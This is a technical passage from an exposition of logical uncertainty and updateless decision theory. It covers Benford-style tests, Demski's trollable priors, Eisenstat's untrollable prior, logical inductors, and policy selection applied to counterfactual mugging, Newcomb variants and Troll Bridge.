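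The numbers in the test are only a sparse selection of the powers of 3, and it is a conjecture that they follow the same law. Frequency alone would not be enough to make log₁₀ 2 the right answer. If every third number in the sequence started with a 1, for example, a good method should notice and give probabilities near 0 and 1. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore assume that no fast program can pick out a subsequence with a different frequency. More exactly, if a program of k bits selects sentences within a time limit, the proportion of truths among the first m it selects must differ from p by less than

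c k √(log log m) / √m,

for some constant c. They call such a sequence an irreducible pattern with probability p, and prove that independent tosses of a biased coin would almost surely produce one. The generalised Benford test requires the right limit on every irreducible pattern. This prevents a method from passing just because someone has programmed in the answer for powers of 3.

Their algorithm passes the generalised test. To judge sentence number N, it compares the sentence with others that a theorem prover can settle in the time available. A short program X picks out a reference class containing the sentence, and a program Y picks out a class that might show the reference class to be misleading. The algorithm goes through the sentences that belong to both classes until it reaches one it can't settle. If it has settled Q sentences and a proportion F are true, a candidate probability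 P receives the penalty

max(K(X), |F − P| √Q / (K(Y) √(log log Q))),

where K is the length of a program in bits. For each Y, the algorithm uses the X with the smallest penalty. It then outputs the P whose penalty is smallest against the worst Y. A wrong P fails eventually because its error stays fixed while √Q grows. The algorithm's running time is at most a constant times T(N) N⁴ log T(N), where T(N) is the time it allows for each proof.

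The result would matter to an agent facing Omega. Suppose Omega asks for $10 if the first digit of one of these huge numbers is not 9, and otherwise pays $100 to an agent that would have paid. By Benford's law, the probability of being asked is about 0.954, so a policy of paying loses $4.97 on average. A bounded-coherence prior whose list contains only the nine sentences giving the possible first digits assigns each a probability of 1/9, because short proofs show that exactly one is true. An agent with this prior puts its chance of being asked at 8/9 and expects to gain $2.22 on average from a policy of paying. It would pay Omega in a long series of such muggings and lose money overall.

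But the algorithm is not a usable commitment prior. It assigns each sentence a probability separately, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that its probabilities for "the agent pays" and "Omega predicts payment" are consistent with each other. These probabilities also depend on sentence length, since longer sentences come later in the list and get more computing time. If we keep putting "not not" in front of a provable sentence, the algorithm's probability approaches 1. The agent could therefore pay when Omega's coin is D and refuse when it is D preceded by enough double negations. For the original Benford sequence, even the guarantee about the limit has little practical value, because each new example is vastly harder to compute than the last.

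### Choosing the limit

A bounded prior requires a choice of L. "Intelligence Metrics" proposes a rule that makes this choice without a decision by the designers. To value an action, the rule uses the deepest level of analysis that doesn't refute the statement that the agent takes that action. In simple problems, an action's consequences have short proofs, while working out what the agent does takes much longer, so the agent can evaluate each option before its reasoning rules any out.

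With the logical coin, this rule can rank the action the agent doesn't take above the one it takes. No level of analysis refutes the action the agent actually takes, so the rule values that action with unlimited reasoning, but it values the alternative with reasoning up to a finite limit. Suppose D is true, and settling it requires deeper analysis than predicting the agent. If the agent pays, the rule values paying at −$10 and refusing at $0. If the agent refuses, the rule values refusing at $0 and paying at $45.

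The designers could instead use the same L for all options, perhaps the length of the longest proof they could check themselves. L has to be large enough to include the proof that links the agent's policy to Omega's prediction, but too small to include a proof that settles D. If the first proof takes 5,000 symbols and the second takes 10^12, many values of L would work. But Omega may use a different program that happens to predict the agent perfectly, and a proof that the two programs always agree could take 10^15 symbols. An L large enough to include this proof would also settle D, while with a smaller L the agent wouldn't know how its policy affects the prediction, so it would see no reason to pay.

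Proof length also depends on the formal system. Extra axioms can make some proofs much shorter, and an ingenious proof may avoid most of a direct computation. The designers may not know which facts have proofs within the limit L until they have searched all the proofs it allows. With an alphabet of two symbols, there are about 10^30 strings of length 100. In the time needed to check them all, the agent could compute a great many digits of π. A small L therefore does not realistically capture what an agent with limited computing power would fail to know.

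Raising L as the agent gets more time does not help. Suppose the shortest proof of D has 10^12 symbols, and the agent raises L by 10^9 symbols a day. It will be willing to pay Omega for about 1,000 days and then change its mind. Benson-Tilsen's first requirement rules out this instability. If the agent keeps L fixed, it can still use later proofs by treating each discovery as an observation, but its prior then has to assign probabilities to what the theorem prover will find.

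## A prior over what a theorem prover will announce

To treat discoveries as observations, an agent needs a prior over the sequence of announcements from a theorem prover that prints true sentences one at a time. The agent assigns a probability to every way the printout might begin, and it learns mathematics by conditioning on what has appeared so far.

This prior suits an updateless agent because the agent's policy can be a function of the printout. For example, the policy could be "if the prover prints D, pay Omega when asked, but bet on D if someone offers an ordinary bet". The agent learns mathematical facts only from the printout, as long as computing the prior more precisely doesn't reveal any.

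Demski built an early prior of this kind in *Naturalistic Logical Updates*. He wanted an agent to treat a proof from its own theorem prover exactly as it would treat one from another computer running the same logic. Christiano's paradox of ignorance arises when these two sources have different effects. Demski's prior draws random sentences and keeps each one that is consistent with those already kept under GLS, a logic for reasoning about what PA can prove. GLS includes the principle that whatever PA proves is true, so the prior gives x probability 1 conditional on "PA proves x". A program can decide what follows in GLS, so the prior is computable. Demski had not shown that its probabilities would converge as proofs arrived, and he later found that they need not.

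### Trolling

Let A and B be open claims that the prior treats as independent fair coins. If the prover prints A → B, meaning "A implies B", it rules out the case in which A is true and B is false. Three equally likely cases remain, and A is true in one of them:

P(A | A → B) = (1/4) / (1/4 + 1/2) = 1/3.

A second consequence, A → C, removes half of A's remaining probability if C has probability 1/2 given A and B. After renormalizing, the probability of A falls to 1/5, and a third such consequence lowers it to 1/9. Each consequence halves the odds of A, so after k consequences its probability is 1/(2ᵏ + 1).

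Consequences of ¬A have the opposite effect. Three of them bring the probability of A back to 1/2, and another three raise it to 8/9. Someone who chooses the order of the theorems can therefore move the agent's belief up and down without telling it anything false. Demski calls this trolling. His real-life example of a drop in belief involves the axiom of choice, which implies that a solid ball can be cut into finitely many pieces and reassembled into two balls of the original size. People who learn this may come to doubt the axiom.

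Trolling can determine whether the agent pays Omega. Four consequences of ¬D raise the probability of D from 1/2 to 16/17, which is above the threshold of 10/11, so the agent should refuse to pay if Omega holds the printout fixed in its counterfactual. Four consequences of D would have lowered the probability to 1/17 and made paying look worth about $93.53.

In *All Mathematicians are Trollable*, Demski proves that this problem affects every computable, propositionally coherent probability assignment that gives no theorem of PA probability 0. If such an assignment gives x a probability strictly between 0 and 1, some sequence of theorems drives that probability arbitrarily close to 0, and another drives it arbitrarily close to 1.

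The proof, which Demski credits mainly to Garrabrant, first looks for a theorem t with P(t | x) ≤ 1/2. Suppose there were none. Every theorem would then have a probability above 1/2 given x, and every sentence that PA refutes would have one below 1/2, because its negation is a theorem. By computing these probabilities, a program could separate PA's theorems from the sentences PA refutes, which is impossible. (If the program can only approximate the probabilities, the argument needs a cut-off slightly above 1/2, which makes no practical difference.)

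Because t is a theorem, so is x → t. Conditioning on x → t removes the cases where x is true and t is false, which make up at least half the probability of x, and it removes none of the cases where x is false. The odds of x therefore fall by at least half. The new assignment meets the same three conditions, so the troll can do this again.

Conditioning on "PA proves t" instead of t, as Demski's GLS prior does, changes which sentences a troll can manipulate but doesn't remove the problem. Under that prior, the probabilities of some undecidable sentences can swing forever, coming arbitrarily close to both 0 and 1. A troll can also mislead the agent about a sentence that PA will eventually prove or refute, until the proof appears. This may matter more than what the agent believes about sentences that PA never settles.

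Demski worried less about hostile outsiders than about the agent's own theorem prover, which might happen to find proofs in a misleading order. One reader noted that if the prover always followed a consequence of x with a matching consequence of ¬x, the probability would stay within a fixed range. But that constrains the prover, and Demski wanted a prior that needs few such assumptions.

### Predicting the order of the theorems

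Someone at MIRI suggested to Demski that the agent goes wrong by ignoring how the evidence was selected. If you watch someone pull balls from a ball pit, your conclusions about the colours in it should depend on whether they pick at random. Similarly, an agent that expects to see a long run of consequences of x should hardly change its beliefs when they appear.

Demski argues in *You Can't Beat a Troll by Predicting It* that this doesn't help. Take an undecidable sentence x and a troll that goes through all the theorems y₁, y₂, y₃ and so on of PA, printing x → yₙ each time. Each announcement multiplies the odds of x by

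P(x → yₙ | x and the earlier announcements).

A good predictor of the troll makes each of these factors close to 1. But their product is the probability that all the announcements are true given x. If this product were positive, random truth values drawn from the prior would have a positive chance of making x and every theorem of PA true, and so of forming a complete, consistent extension of PA. No program can produce such an extension with positive probability, even using random bits, so the product is zero and the probability of x tends to 0.

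A single troll of this kind defeats every prior that Demski's theorem covers, even if the agent has far more computing power than the troll. An agent can protect itself by proving each theorem before the troll prints it, since it then learns nothing from the announcement. This works only if the troll has no influence on which theorems the agent looks for. Even then, the agent's own search may find theorems in a bad order.

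### Eisenstat's prior

Sam Eisenstat found a prior that no order of announcements can troll in this way, and Demski described it in *An Untrollable Mathematician* (2018). It draws sentences according to weights μ(φ), as the random-extension prior does, but with two changes:

1. The process discards a sentence only if it contradicts the earlier ones by the meanings of "and", "or" and "not" alone.
2. The order of the draws stands for the order of the announcements. When the prover prints its nth sentence, the agent conditions on that sentence being the nth in the sequence.

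The second change protects the agent from trolling. The general theorem applies to an agent that conditions on t, or on PA proving t, whereas this agent conditions on t appearing at a particular position. All later draws are still to come, and they use the original weights. If the printout hasn't settled φ, the next sentence is φ with probability at least μ(φ) and ¬φ with probability at least μ(¬φ). Therefore

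μ(φ) ≤ P(φ | printout) ≤ 1 − μ(¬φ).

For a simple comparison, suppose that A, B₁, B₂ and so on up to Bₖ all have the same weight, that their negations have this weight too, and that no other draws matter. The prover has printed A → B₁, A → B₂ and so on up to A → Bₖ. A comes out true only if the process draws it before ¬A and before the negation of any of the k consequences. If the process draws B₁ first, ¬B₁ can no longer appear, so that consequence stops being a threat to A. The probability of A works out at

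(1 − 2^(−(k+1))) / (k + 1).

| Consequences of A printed | Fair coins, conditioning on the sentences | Eisenstat's prior, equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 3/8 |
| 2 | 1/5 | 7/24 |
| 3 | 1/9 | 15/64 |
| 10 | 1/1025 | about 1/11 |

The probability still falls, but more slowly. It can't keep falling towards zero, because the weights add up to 1 and a troll eventually runs out of consequences with enough weight to matter.

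The probabilities also converge, whatever order the announcements come in. Suppose a sentence φ has weight 1/1000, and a finite list of sentences includes φ and leaves out sentences with a total weight of only 1/200,000. The chance of drawing a sentence off the list before drawing φ is below 0.5%. There are only finitely many ways to mark the listed sentences true or false, so the announcements eventually stop ruling out more of these markings. After that, announcements can affect φ only through sentences off the list, so they hardly change its probability. The limit depends only on which sentences the prover eventually prints. If it prints every theorem of PA, the limit is coherent over PA.

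Unlike the random-extension prior, Eisenstat's prior is computable. A truth table can test propositional consistency, although its size doubles with each additional unanalysed sentence. The process almost surely reaches φ or ¬φ, and a program can calculate how many draws it must consider to make the remaining error as small as required. Running the program longer reduces this error without adding facts, so the prior meets Benson-Tilsen's first requirement.

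The guarantee against trolling is weak for most sentences. A reader of *An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated*, a hand-drawn presentation of the result, pointed out that only finitely many sentences can have a weight above any given level. The bound keeps D below Omega's threshold of 10/11 only if ¬D has a weight of at least 1/11, and at most ten sentences can have that much. A sentence about a distant digit of π might have a weight of 2^(−100), and the bound then allows almost any probability. Even with the equal weights in the table, ten consequences of ¬D are enough to push D just past the threshold, while four are enough with the fair coins.

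Defenders of the prior replied in the comments that its probabilities are still far from arbitrary, because they come from a distribution over propositionally consistent worlds and eventually converge. They conceded that it resists trolling in a slightly "cheaty" way. No matter how many consequences of A the agent has seen, it expects later announcements to be random draws from the same weights, so it never learns that a troll is choosing them. The agent also expects the prover to settle every sentence eventually, which a prover for PA will never do.

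### Learning constraints from the announcements

An agent with Eisenstat's prior is also slow to notice patterns in the truths themselves. In *Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty*, Diffractor tried to fix this by borrowing from the modified random-extension prior, which draws programs that print lists of sentences. However long we run such a program, it might still print φ later, so no amount of computation would guarantee a given accuracy for P(φ). Diffractor's prior therefore draws programs that receive a finished list of sentences and must accept or reject it within a fixed time limit.

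Each of these programs constrains which sentences can appear together. One possible program rejects any propositionally inconsistent list, and if it were the only program, the result would be Eisenstat's prior. Another rejects any list that contains both "machine t printed φ" and ¬φ, which amounts to trusting machine t.

Diffractor's process keeps a pool of constraints and repeats these steps:

1. Draw a random program. Add it to the pool if it keeps to its time limit, accepts the sequence so far, and isn't on the list of banned programs.
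2. Draw a sentence φ, with φ and ¬φ equally likely.
3. Run every program in the pool on the sequence extended by φ and on the sequence extended by ¬φ. Ban any program that runs out of time or rejects both.
4. Compare the total weight of the programs that accept only φ with the total weight of those that accept only ¬φ. Add φ or ¬φ to the sequence at random, with probabilities in proportion to these totals, and ban the programs on the losing side.

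The weights matter when constraints disagree. Suppose one program requires every sentence in some series to be true, while another requires the first thousand to be true and the next to be false. Both fit everything announced so far. If the second program is ten bits longer, it has about 1/1000 of the first program's weight, so the next sentence gets a probability of about 0.999. If the agent settled such disputes with a fair coin, it would get half of them wrong forever. True announcements never rule out a constraint that holds, but they do rule out any competing constraint they contradict. Diffractor argues that the total weight of the competing constraints therefore tends to zero.

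If this is right, an agent could learn to trust a machine whose proofs are too long to check, without giving positive probability to an infinite list of claims. The agent could also be uncertain about huge formulas built from "and", "or" and "not". Eisenstat's prior gives probability 1 to every tautology, including those whose truth tables are too big to write out, but Diffractor's process can start without this constraint.

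No agent with a computable prior can learn everything about a theorem prover, though. Suppose an agent believed every announcement and became 60% confident that the prover would eventually print all of PA's theorems. Every theorem would then have a probability of at least 0.6, and every sentence that PA refutes would have a probability of at most 0.4. A program could use these probabilities to separate the two groups, which is impossible.

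Diffractor labelled the expected benefits "handwaving", and an update to the post reports a problem with one of the constraints, which forbids a list from containing φ together with some premises and the statement that those premises imply ¬φ. Diffractor hoped that this would achieve the effect of full propositional consistency with less computation. But the process can reach a sequence where this constraint rejects both φ and ¬φ, and step 3 then bans that sequence. The prior therefore comes to assign a probability near 1 to the event that a rule which has always held will stop holding. Diffractor suggested letting the process halt at such points and rescaling the remaining probabilities, and said that the result could still be computed to any accuracy, but that the bounds were very loose.

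Predicting the announcements is also difficult in this framework. The prior stays computable only if the process is almost certain to settle any given sentence within a known number of steps. But an agent may have good reason to think its prover won't settle a particular sentence for an astronomically long time, and Diffractor found no way to reconcile that belief with the requirement.

### What the agent learns about its policies

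Benson-Tilsen's second requirement, that the prior reflect the consequences of policies, is harder for these priors to meet. Let E be the sentence "Omega's program predicts payment exactly when the agent's program pays". Before the prover prints anything, nothing in particular makes Eisenstat's prior assign E a higher probability than ¬E. If D and E both have probability 1/2 whatever the agent's policy is, paying loses $5 on average, as it does under the coin-flip prior.

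The printout can supply the missing link between the agent's policy and Omega's prediction. If the prover prints E before anything that bears on D, the prediction matches the policy in every remaining sequence, and paying is worth $45. If the prover prints D first, E comes too late to help an agent that judges its policy from the beginning, because the prize lies in the sequences that start with ¬D, where the prior gives E only an even chance. The designers could avoid this by making E an initial announcement, but only for predictors they had thought of.

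Diffractor's version might do better with unfamiliar predictors. After many announcements that earlier predictors matched the agent's behaviour, most of the weight would be on a constraint that predictors match it, so the agent could expect the next predictor to match too. This depends on the unproved claim that the process learns such constraints.

The requirement that the agent learn from computations has a similar gap. An agent with Eisenstat's prior can bet on a digit of π once its own prover has printed it. If a pocket calculator displays the digit, the agent can't use it until the prover has printed a sentence connecting the calculator's output to π. In *Questioning GLS-Coherence*, Demski raises a related objection to his own earlier prior, which links x to "PA proves x". The agent could imagine its later self having what looks like a proof of x when PA doesn't prove x. It would need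 a special "pipe" from its theorem prover to its beliefs, so it would not treat all provers alike after all.

Demski sketched a decision theory for the GLS prior in which the agent chooses a program by its expected utility, as in the 2013 workshop's method. He says the search is computable but infeasible if there are finitely many programs and the utilities are whole numbers. He gives no such sketch for Eisenstat's prior in *An Untrollable Mathematician*, and Diffractor doesn't list a decision theory among the next steps for the extension. In a later construction, Bayesian logical induction, Eisenstat returned to the problem of learning mathematics by conditioning.

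Demski also came to doubt that an updateless agent has to learn mathematics by conditioning. In *Questioning GLS-Coherence*, he separates two kinds of approval that an agent can give to its later beliefs. It might require them to equal its present probabilities conditional on the proofs it will have seen. Or it might only require that

P(φ | the later self gives φ probability p) = p,

where the agent imagines knowing all of its later self's probabilities. The second condition is enough for the agent to approve of plans that its later self makes using those probabilities. The first follows from it only if the agent can predict with certainty how its later self will react to each proof, and that reaction may take more computation than the agent can now do. Demski therefore suggested that the prior could be very simple, with almost no structure beyond this kind of trust in a good method of learning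 from proofs.

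## An early state of a logical inductor

Demski's idea of a simple prior that trusts a good method of learning from proofs works only if such a method exists. The most developed candidate is logical induction, which Garrabrant and colleagues published in 2016. A logical inductor assigns probabilities to sentences and improves them day by day, often long before anyone could find the proofs. An updateless agent could use an early day's probabilities to choose its policy, and the policy could then use the much better probabilities of a later day.

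### Beliefs as market prices

Logical induction treats each sentence as a share worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. On day n the market sets a price Pₙ(φ) between 0 and 1 for every sentence φ, and anyone may buy or sell at that price. If D, the sentence about the distant binary digit of π, costs 50 cents, its probability that day is 1/2.

A theorem prover outputs a finite list of theorems each day and never removes any. In the standard example, the list for day n contains every theorem of PA with a proof of at most n characters. A world is plausible on day n if it respects the meanings of "and", "or" and "not" and makes every theorem listed so far true.

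Traders are programs that bet against the prices. Each day a trader outputs a strategy, which gives the number of shares of each sentence to buy or sell as a function of the prices up to and including that day's. One simple strategy sells δ shares of "not not φ" and buys δ shares of φ when "not not φ" costs δ more than φ. This trade makes money without any information about whether φ is true. A trader is efficient if a program can write out its strategy for day n in time polynomial in n.

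A trader exploits the market if it can win an unlimited amount while risking a limited one. More exactly, its net worth, taken over every day and every world plausible on that day, must have a lower bound but no upper bound. Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents and a trader buys one share a day. If the prover publishes the theorem on day 10, the trader's net worth never falls below -$4.50. From day 10 on, all its shares are worth $1 in every plausible world, so its net worth grows by 50 cents a day forever.

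A trader can also profit from sentences that PA never settles. Suppose it buys ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents, for $5 in total. If the prover then publishes "φ or ψ", the holding is worth at least $10 in every plausible world, even if PA proves neither φ nor ψ.

A market meets the logical induction criterion if no efficient trader exploits it. A logical inductor is a computable sequence of prices that meets this criterion, and Garrabrant and colleagues prove that one exists for every theorem prover of this kind.

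The definition also requires each strategy to be a continuous function of the prices. Otherwise, there might be no workable price for a sentence such as "the price of this sentence today is below 50 cents". At any price below 50 cents the sentence is true and a trader would buy it, and at any other price it is false and the trader would sell. A continuous strategy that buys at low prices and sells at high ones must do neither at some price in between.

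### How the algorithm finds prices

Consider a single trader first. For any set of prices, the algorithm can work out how many shares of each sentence the trader would buy, counting sales as negative purchases. It then considers the adjustment

new price = max(0, min(1, old price + shares bought)).

This is a continuous map from the set of possible prices to itself, so by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem it leaves at least one assignment of prices unchanged. At those prices, the trader buys only sentences priced at $1 and sells only sentences priced at $0, so none of its trades can make money in any world. For example, a trader that buys 0.6 − p shares of D at price p leaves the price unchanged at 60 cents, where it stops trading.

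A program can find rational prices close to such a point by brute-force search. The algorithm accepts any prices at which the trader gains at most 2^(−n) dollars on day n, no matter which world is actual, so the trader's total gain stays below $1.

To deal with all efficient traders, the algorithm combines them into one. It lists them, lets the kth trader start on day k, and makes a copy of each trader for every whole-dollar budget b. A copy's trades shrink whenever they could lose more than its budget. The combined trader makes 2^(−k−b) times the trades of the kth trader with budget b. Its losses from all the copies together can't exceed

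Σ 2^(−k−b) b = 2 dollars,

with the sum over all positive whole numbers k and b. If some efficient trader exploited the market, one of its copies would too. The combined trader would then win an unlimited amount from that copy and lose at most $2 on the rest. But the prices hold its total gain below $1, so no efficient trader exploits the market.

### Why the prices suit the mugging

The criterion makes prices reflect patterns among theorems before the proofs are found. If a fast program can list the theorems φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, …, then Pₙ(φₙ) → 1, however long the proofs are. Otherwise a trader could buy φₙ whenever it cost less than 1 − ε, wait for the proof, profit by at least ε, and repeat forever. So in a series of muggings, the price of "Omega predicts payment exactly when the agent pays" approaches $1 if PA proves each case. The modified random-extension prior also has this property.

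Logical inductors also match frequencies, which inductive coherence doesn't require. Suppose a fraction p of the sentences in a sequence are true, and no efficient rule based on the prices can pick out a subsequence with a different fraction. Then Pₙ(φₙ) → p. If distant digits of π are as hard to predict as they seem, then until the market has time to settle the question, a claim that such a decimal digit is a 7 will cost about 10 cents, and D will cost about 50 cents. During that time, the prices combine a fair coin with a reliable link between the agent's policy and Omega's prediction, and paying is worth about $45.

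The price of D doesn't stay at 50 cents, though. Every price converges, and the limiting prices are coherent over PA, so the price of D approaches 0 or 1. As with the random-extension prior, the agent has to take its commitment prior from one stage.

### Letting an early stage choose the policy

Demski came to this idea through a problem with exploration, described in *Predictable Exploration*. An agent that never takes an action may have badly wrong beliefs about its consequences, so many designs make the agent occasionally take each action at random. But random exploration only shows what happens when the agent takes the action unpredictably. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor puts $1 million in a closed box if it expects the agent to take that box alone, and the agent may also take an open box that holds $100. If the agent leaves the open box behind only when the predictor can't foresee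 it, the closed box will be empty each time, and the agent will conclude that leaving the open box is a mistake.

If an agent decided by the prices of an earlier stage, anyone who could run the market for longer could predict its actions, even when it explored. The agent would also be less intelligent, because it would ignore everything the market had learned since. Demski therefore proposed, in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017), that the early stage should choose a policy for using the later one.

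The agent faces a series of decision problems numbered by n. For problem n it has time to run the inductor to stage n, but it chooses its policy at a much earlier stage, m = f(n). The rule is

πₙ = argmax Eₘ[Uₙ | πₙ = π], with π ranging over Πₘ,

where Πₘ is the set of policies under consideration, Uₙ is the utility the agent gets in problem n, and Eₘ is the expectation according to the prices at stage m. The agent then runs the inductor to stage n and takes the action πₙ(Pₙ). If f(n) is log₂ n, for example, the prices of stage 20 choose the policy for problem 1,000,000, and the policy can consult the prices of stage 1,000,000.

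The commitment prior here is Pₘ, which is a small prior in Benson-Tilsen's terms.

Stage m has good prices only for fairly short sentences, so a sentence that writes out the problem's number n in full may not be trading yet. In the full version of the rule, the early stage therefore treats n as uncertain. Demski expects this to do little harm because the policy can look up sentences about the true n once it has the later prices. He also assumes a stronger inductor that even traders with exponential running time can't exploit.

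The agent still needs to explore, so it sometimes follows a policy chosen at random from Πₘ. Demski gets the randomness from sentences that refer to their own prices. One such sentence is "my price at stage m is below 1%". If its price were clearly below 1%, traders would profit by buying it, and if it were clearly above, by selling it. The price therefore stays so close to 1% that the traders' continuous strategies can't exploit the difference. The agent can explore whenever the sentence is true. At stage m this looks like an event with a 1% chance, but anyone who runs the market longer can work out when it will happen.

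### How fast the set of policies can grow

Πₘ must grow with m so that it eventually includes the best policy. If it grows too fast, however, the agent will tend to choose policies whose value it has overestimated. Suppose a thousand policies are all really worth $5, and the market's estimates of them have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of $1. The argmax will pick the policy with the highest estimate, which will be about $8.24 on average. The estimate for each policy may become accurate in time, but if new policies are added quickly enough, most of the set will be poorly estimated at every stage.

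Slower growth lets traders correct this. If the market regularly overestimates the policies that the argmax picks, a trader can find all the policies with estimates close to the maximum and bet against them all, since a continuous strategy can't single out the exact maximum. Πₘ has to be small enough for the trader to search within its time limit at stage m. Demski didn't work out the permitted growth rate, but he thought it quite likely that a suitable one exists.

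The policies also have to be simple, because the number of possible policies grows very quickly with the number of prices they use. A single price, rounded to the nearest 10 cents, has 11 possible values, so there are 2^11 = 2,048 policies for choosing between two actions based on it. Ten prices have 11^10, or about 26 billion, possible combinations of values, which gives 2^(11^10) policies. Demski hoped that policies based on a few key prices would be enough, but he had no rule for choosing the prices.

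A policy could be any program, including one that ignores Pₙ and builds a different system of beliefs from scratch. The policies that matter in the standard problems are much simpler. One of them takes the action with the highest expected utility according to Pₙ.

### The problems it solves

In the mugging with a logical coin, the agent eventually pays whenever the digit is too hard for the market to settle by stage f(n). The early prices give D a probability of about 1/2, so the policy of paying has the higher expected utility. The market may have computed the digit by stage n, but the agent still pays when Omega asks because it follows the policy chosen from the earlier prices. If f grows more slowly, the agent pays in more cases. For example, suppose the market settles a digit at stage 500. In problem 1,000,000, an agent with f(n) = log₂ n treats that digit as uncertain, while an agent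 with f(n) = √n chooses its policy using the prices at stage 1,000 and refuses if the digit is 1.

One reader suggested that the agent could look for muggings at the very beginning and decide then what to do about them, perhaps by committing to ignore the coin. Demski replied that the initial prices are too poor for the agent to recognise a mugging. He also thought that information doesn't divide neatly into facts to use and facts to ignore, and that the agent should ask more generally how its action should respond to each piece of information, which is what a policy specifies.

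Policy selection also handles a version of Newcomb's problem called Agent Simulates Predictor, in which the agent has more computing power than the predictor. Suppose the predictor can run the market only to some stage between f(n) and n. An agent that decides at stage n can simulate the predictor and find out whether the closed box is full. Either way, taking both boxes gives it another $100. But the predictor learns that such an agent takes both boxes, so it leaves the closed box empty, and the agent gets $100 instead of $1 million.

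With policy selection, the agent chooses its policy early enough for the predictor to reproduce the choice. The predictor then responds to the policy, and the prices at stage f(n) can reflect this, so the agent chooses to take only the closed box. The exact policy depends on how the predictor fills the box. If it fills the box whenever the probability of one-boxing is at least 95%, the best policy is to take one box with a probability just above 95%, which earns about $5 more on average than always taking one box. If the amount in the box is proportional to that probability, the best policy is always to take one box.

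An agent that relies on proofs can't easily do the same. Suppose the agent reasons in PA and the predictor reasons in PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent. A comment on *Predictable Exploration* points out that the agent would need to stop early enough for the predictor to prove what it will do, but late enough to check that the predictor's limited search produces no false results. A version of Löb's theorem makes it unlikely that any proof length satisfies both conditions. A logical inductor probably has a suitable stage, because it can learn from experience to rely on a stronger system's results.

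Demski also applies the method to a blackmail problem. A reliable predictor sends the agent a letter demanding $1,000 if either a rare disaster is about to happen or the agent will pay on receiving the letter, but not both. If the disaster has a 1% chance, an agent whose policy is to pay gets the letter 99% of the time and loses $990 on average. An agent whose policy is to refuse gets the letter only when the disaster is coming. The disaster is equally likely under both policies, so an agent using policy selection refuses.

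For some problems the outcome depends on the information available at the early stage as well as on f. Suppose a designer runs an agent's program only after establishing that the agent will plant flowers. Planting makes the agent worse off, but the agent would rather plant than never exist. If the agent's existence is still uncertain under the prices at stage f(n), the policy of planting looks best. If the theorem prover starts with axioms or sensory data from which the early stage can infer that the agent exists, planting looks harmful with no benefit in return. Making f grow more slowly won't help if that information is available from the first day.

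### Troll Bridge

Policy selection appears to fail on a problem called Troll Bridge. An agent wants to cross a bridge, but a troll blows the bridge up if the agent crosses while exploring. Crossing at any other time is safe. An agent that starts out pessimistic about crossing will cross only when it explores, so it will see an explosion every time and never learn that crossing can be safe.

An agent that starts out optimistic also seems to end up refusing to cross. The argument, which Demski credits mainly to Sam Eisenstat, uses Löb's theorem: if PA proves "if PA proves B, then B", then PA proves B. Let B be "if the agent crosses, the bridge blows up", for some large n.

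1. Suppose that the theorem prover has proved B by stage f(n).
2. Suppose also that the agent crosses. Either it is exploring, or the prices at stage f(n) rate crossing above staying.
3. By this stage the prices are nearly consistent with what the prover has published. Since B is among the published theorems, the prices treat crossing as leading to an explosion and rate it below staying.
4. So the agent must be exploring, and the troll blows up the bridge.

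This argument derives B from the assumption that B has a proof. PA can carry out the same derivation, so by Löb's theorem it proves B outright. Once the proof appears, the agent stays on its side of the bridge except when it explores. B is then true only because of how the agent responds to the proof.

If f grows more slowly, the agent still stops crossing, but later. If f(n) = log₂ n and the proof appears at stage 500, the agent stops crossing at about problem 2^500. It would keep crossing forever only if f stopped growing before reaching the stage where the proof appears and the prices at f's final stage favoured crossing.

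Demski had not checked the argument in detail. A commenter doubted it, partly because of the phrase "sufficiently large" in the formal version. The commenter suggested testing the argument on a market in which one trader holds 90% of the initial wealth and bets heavily that crossing is good. Demski replied that such a trader would lose its money at once if prices jump to $1 as soon as a theorem appears. He acknowledged that step 3 might fail in a market where prices rise quickly but don't jump.

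### No guarantee for any particular early stage

All these results concern what the agent does for sufficiently large n. They guarantee nothing about a particular early stage, because the logical induction criterion constrains only the long run. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that changing a market's prices on finitely many days doesn't affect whether it is a logical inductor. In their example, a logical inductor is still a logical inductor after every price on day 23 is set to zero.

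The proof is simple when each day's prices form a finite list, as they do in the algorithm above. Suppose an efficient trader exploits the altered market. We can write a second trader that stores the altered prices, makes no trades on the altered days, and otherwise trades as the first does. The two traders' winnings differ only by the results of finitely many days' trades, and those results are bounded. The second trader therefore exploits the original market, so the original market wasn't a logical inductor either.

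This is a serious problem for an agent that takes its commitment prior from an early stage. Suppose f(n) is 1,000 for the problem the agent faces. We can replace the prices of the first thousand days with any numbers and still have a logical inductor. If we set the price of D to 95 cents, or make Omega's prediction independent of the agent's policy, the agent refuses to pay. Suitable prices could make any policy in the set look best.

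An unaltered run of the algorithm doesn't avoid the problem, since its early prices depend on the order in which it lists the traders. Suppose only two traders bet on D. One buys 0.98 − p shares at price p, the other buys 0.5 − p, and neither is near its budget limit. If the first is number 1 on the list and the second is number 5, the first has 16 times the weight, and the price at which their orders cancel is

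(16 × 0.98 + 0.5)/17 ≈ 0.95.

If they swap places, the price is about 0.53. The agent refuses to pay Omega in the first case and pays in the second. Over a long series of hard digits, the trader that values D at 98 cents would lose its budget, and the order would stop mattering. But early on, the prover has settled few of these bets. On day 20, only the first twenty traders on the list take part, whatever they are.

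The algorithm also gives a price of zero to every sentence that no current trader bets on. If "the agent's policy is π" is one of these sentences, then the expected utility of π is zero divided by zero, so the early stage can't be used to compare π with other policies.

There is also no general way to compute how long to wait. Suppose a program could take any theorem φ and any margin ε and return a day after which the price of φ stays above 1 − ε. We could then decide whether an arbitrary sentence is a theorem by running two searches at once, one for a proof and one for a margin ε and a day after the program's deadline on which the price is at or below 1 − ε. If the sentence is a theorem, only the first search can succeed. If it isn't, its limiting price is below 1, so the second search succeeds. But no program can decide which sentences are theorems of PA, so no program can compute these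 deadlines. This doesn't rule out bounds for particular sentences, such as the one linking Omega's prediction to the agent's policy. Garrabrant and colleagues leave open how running time relates to speed of convergence.

Demski and colleagues write that the early beliefs "can be almost anything", and they accept that this makes it doubtful whether an agent should do what it would have committed itself to at that point. A logical inductor may be certain of something false on finitely many days, because its later prices can move away from 0 or 1, which ordinary conditioning doesn't allow. This ability to recover helps an agent that keeps using the newest prices, but not one that has already chosen its policy using the prices from one of those days.

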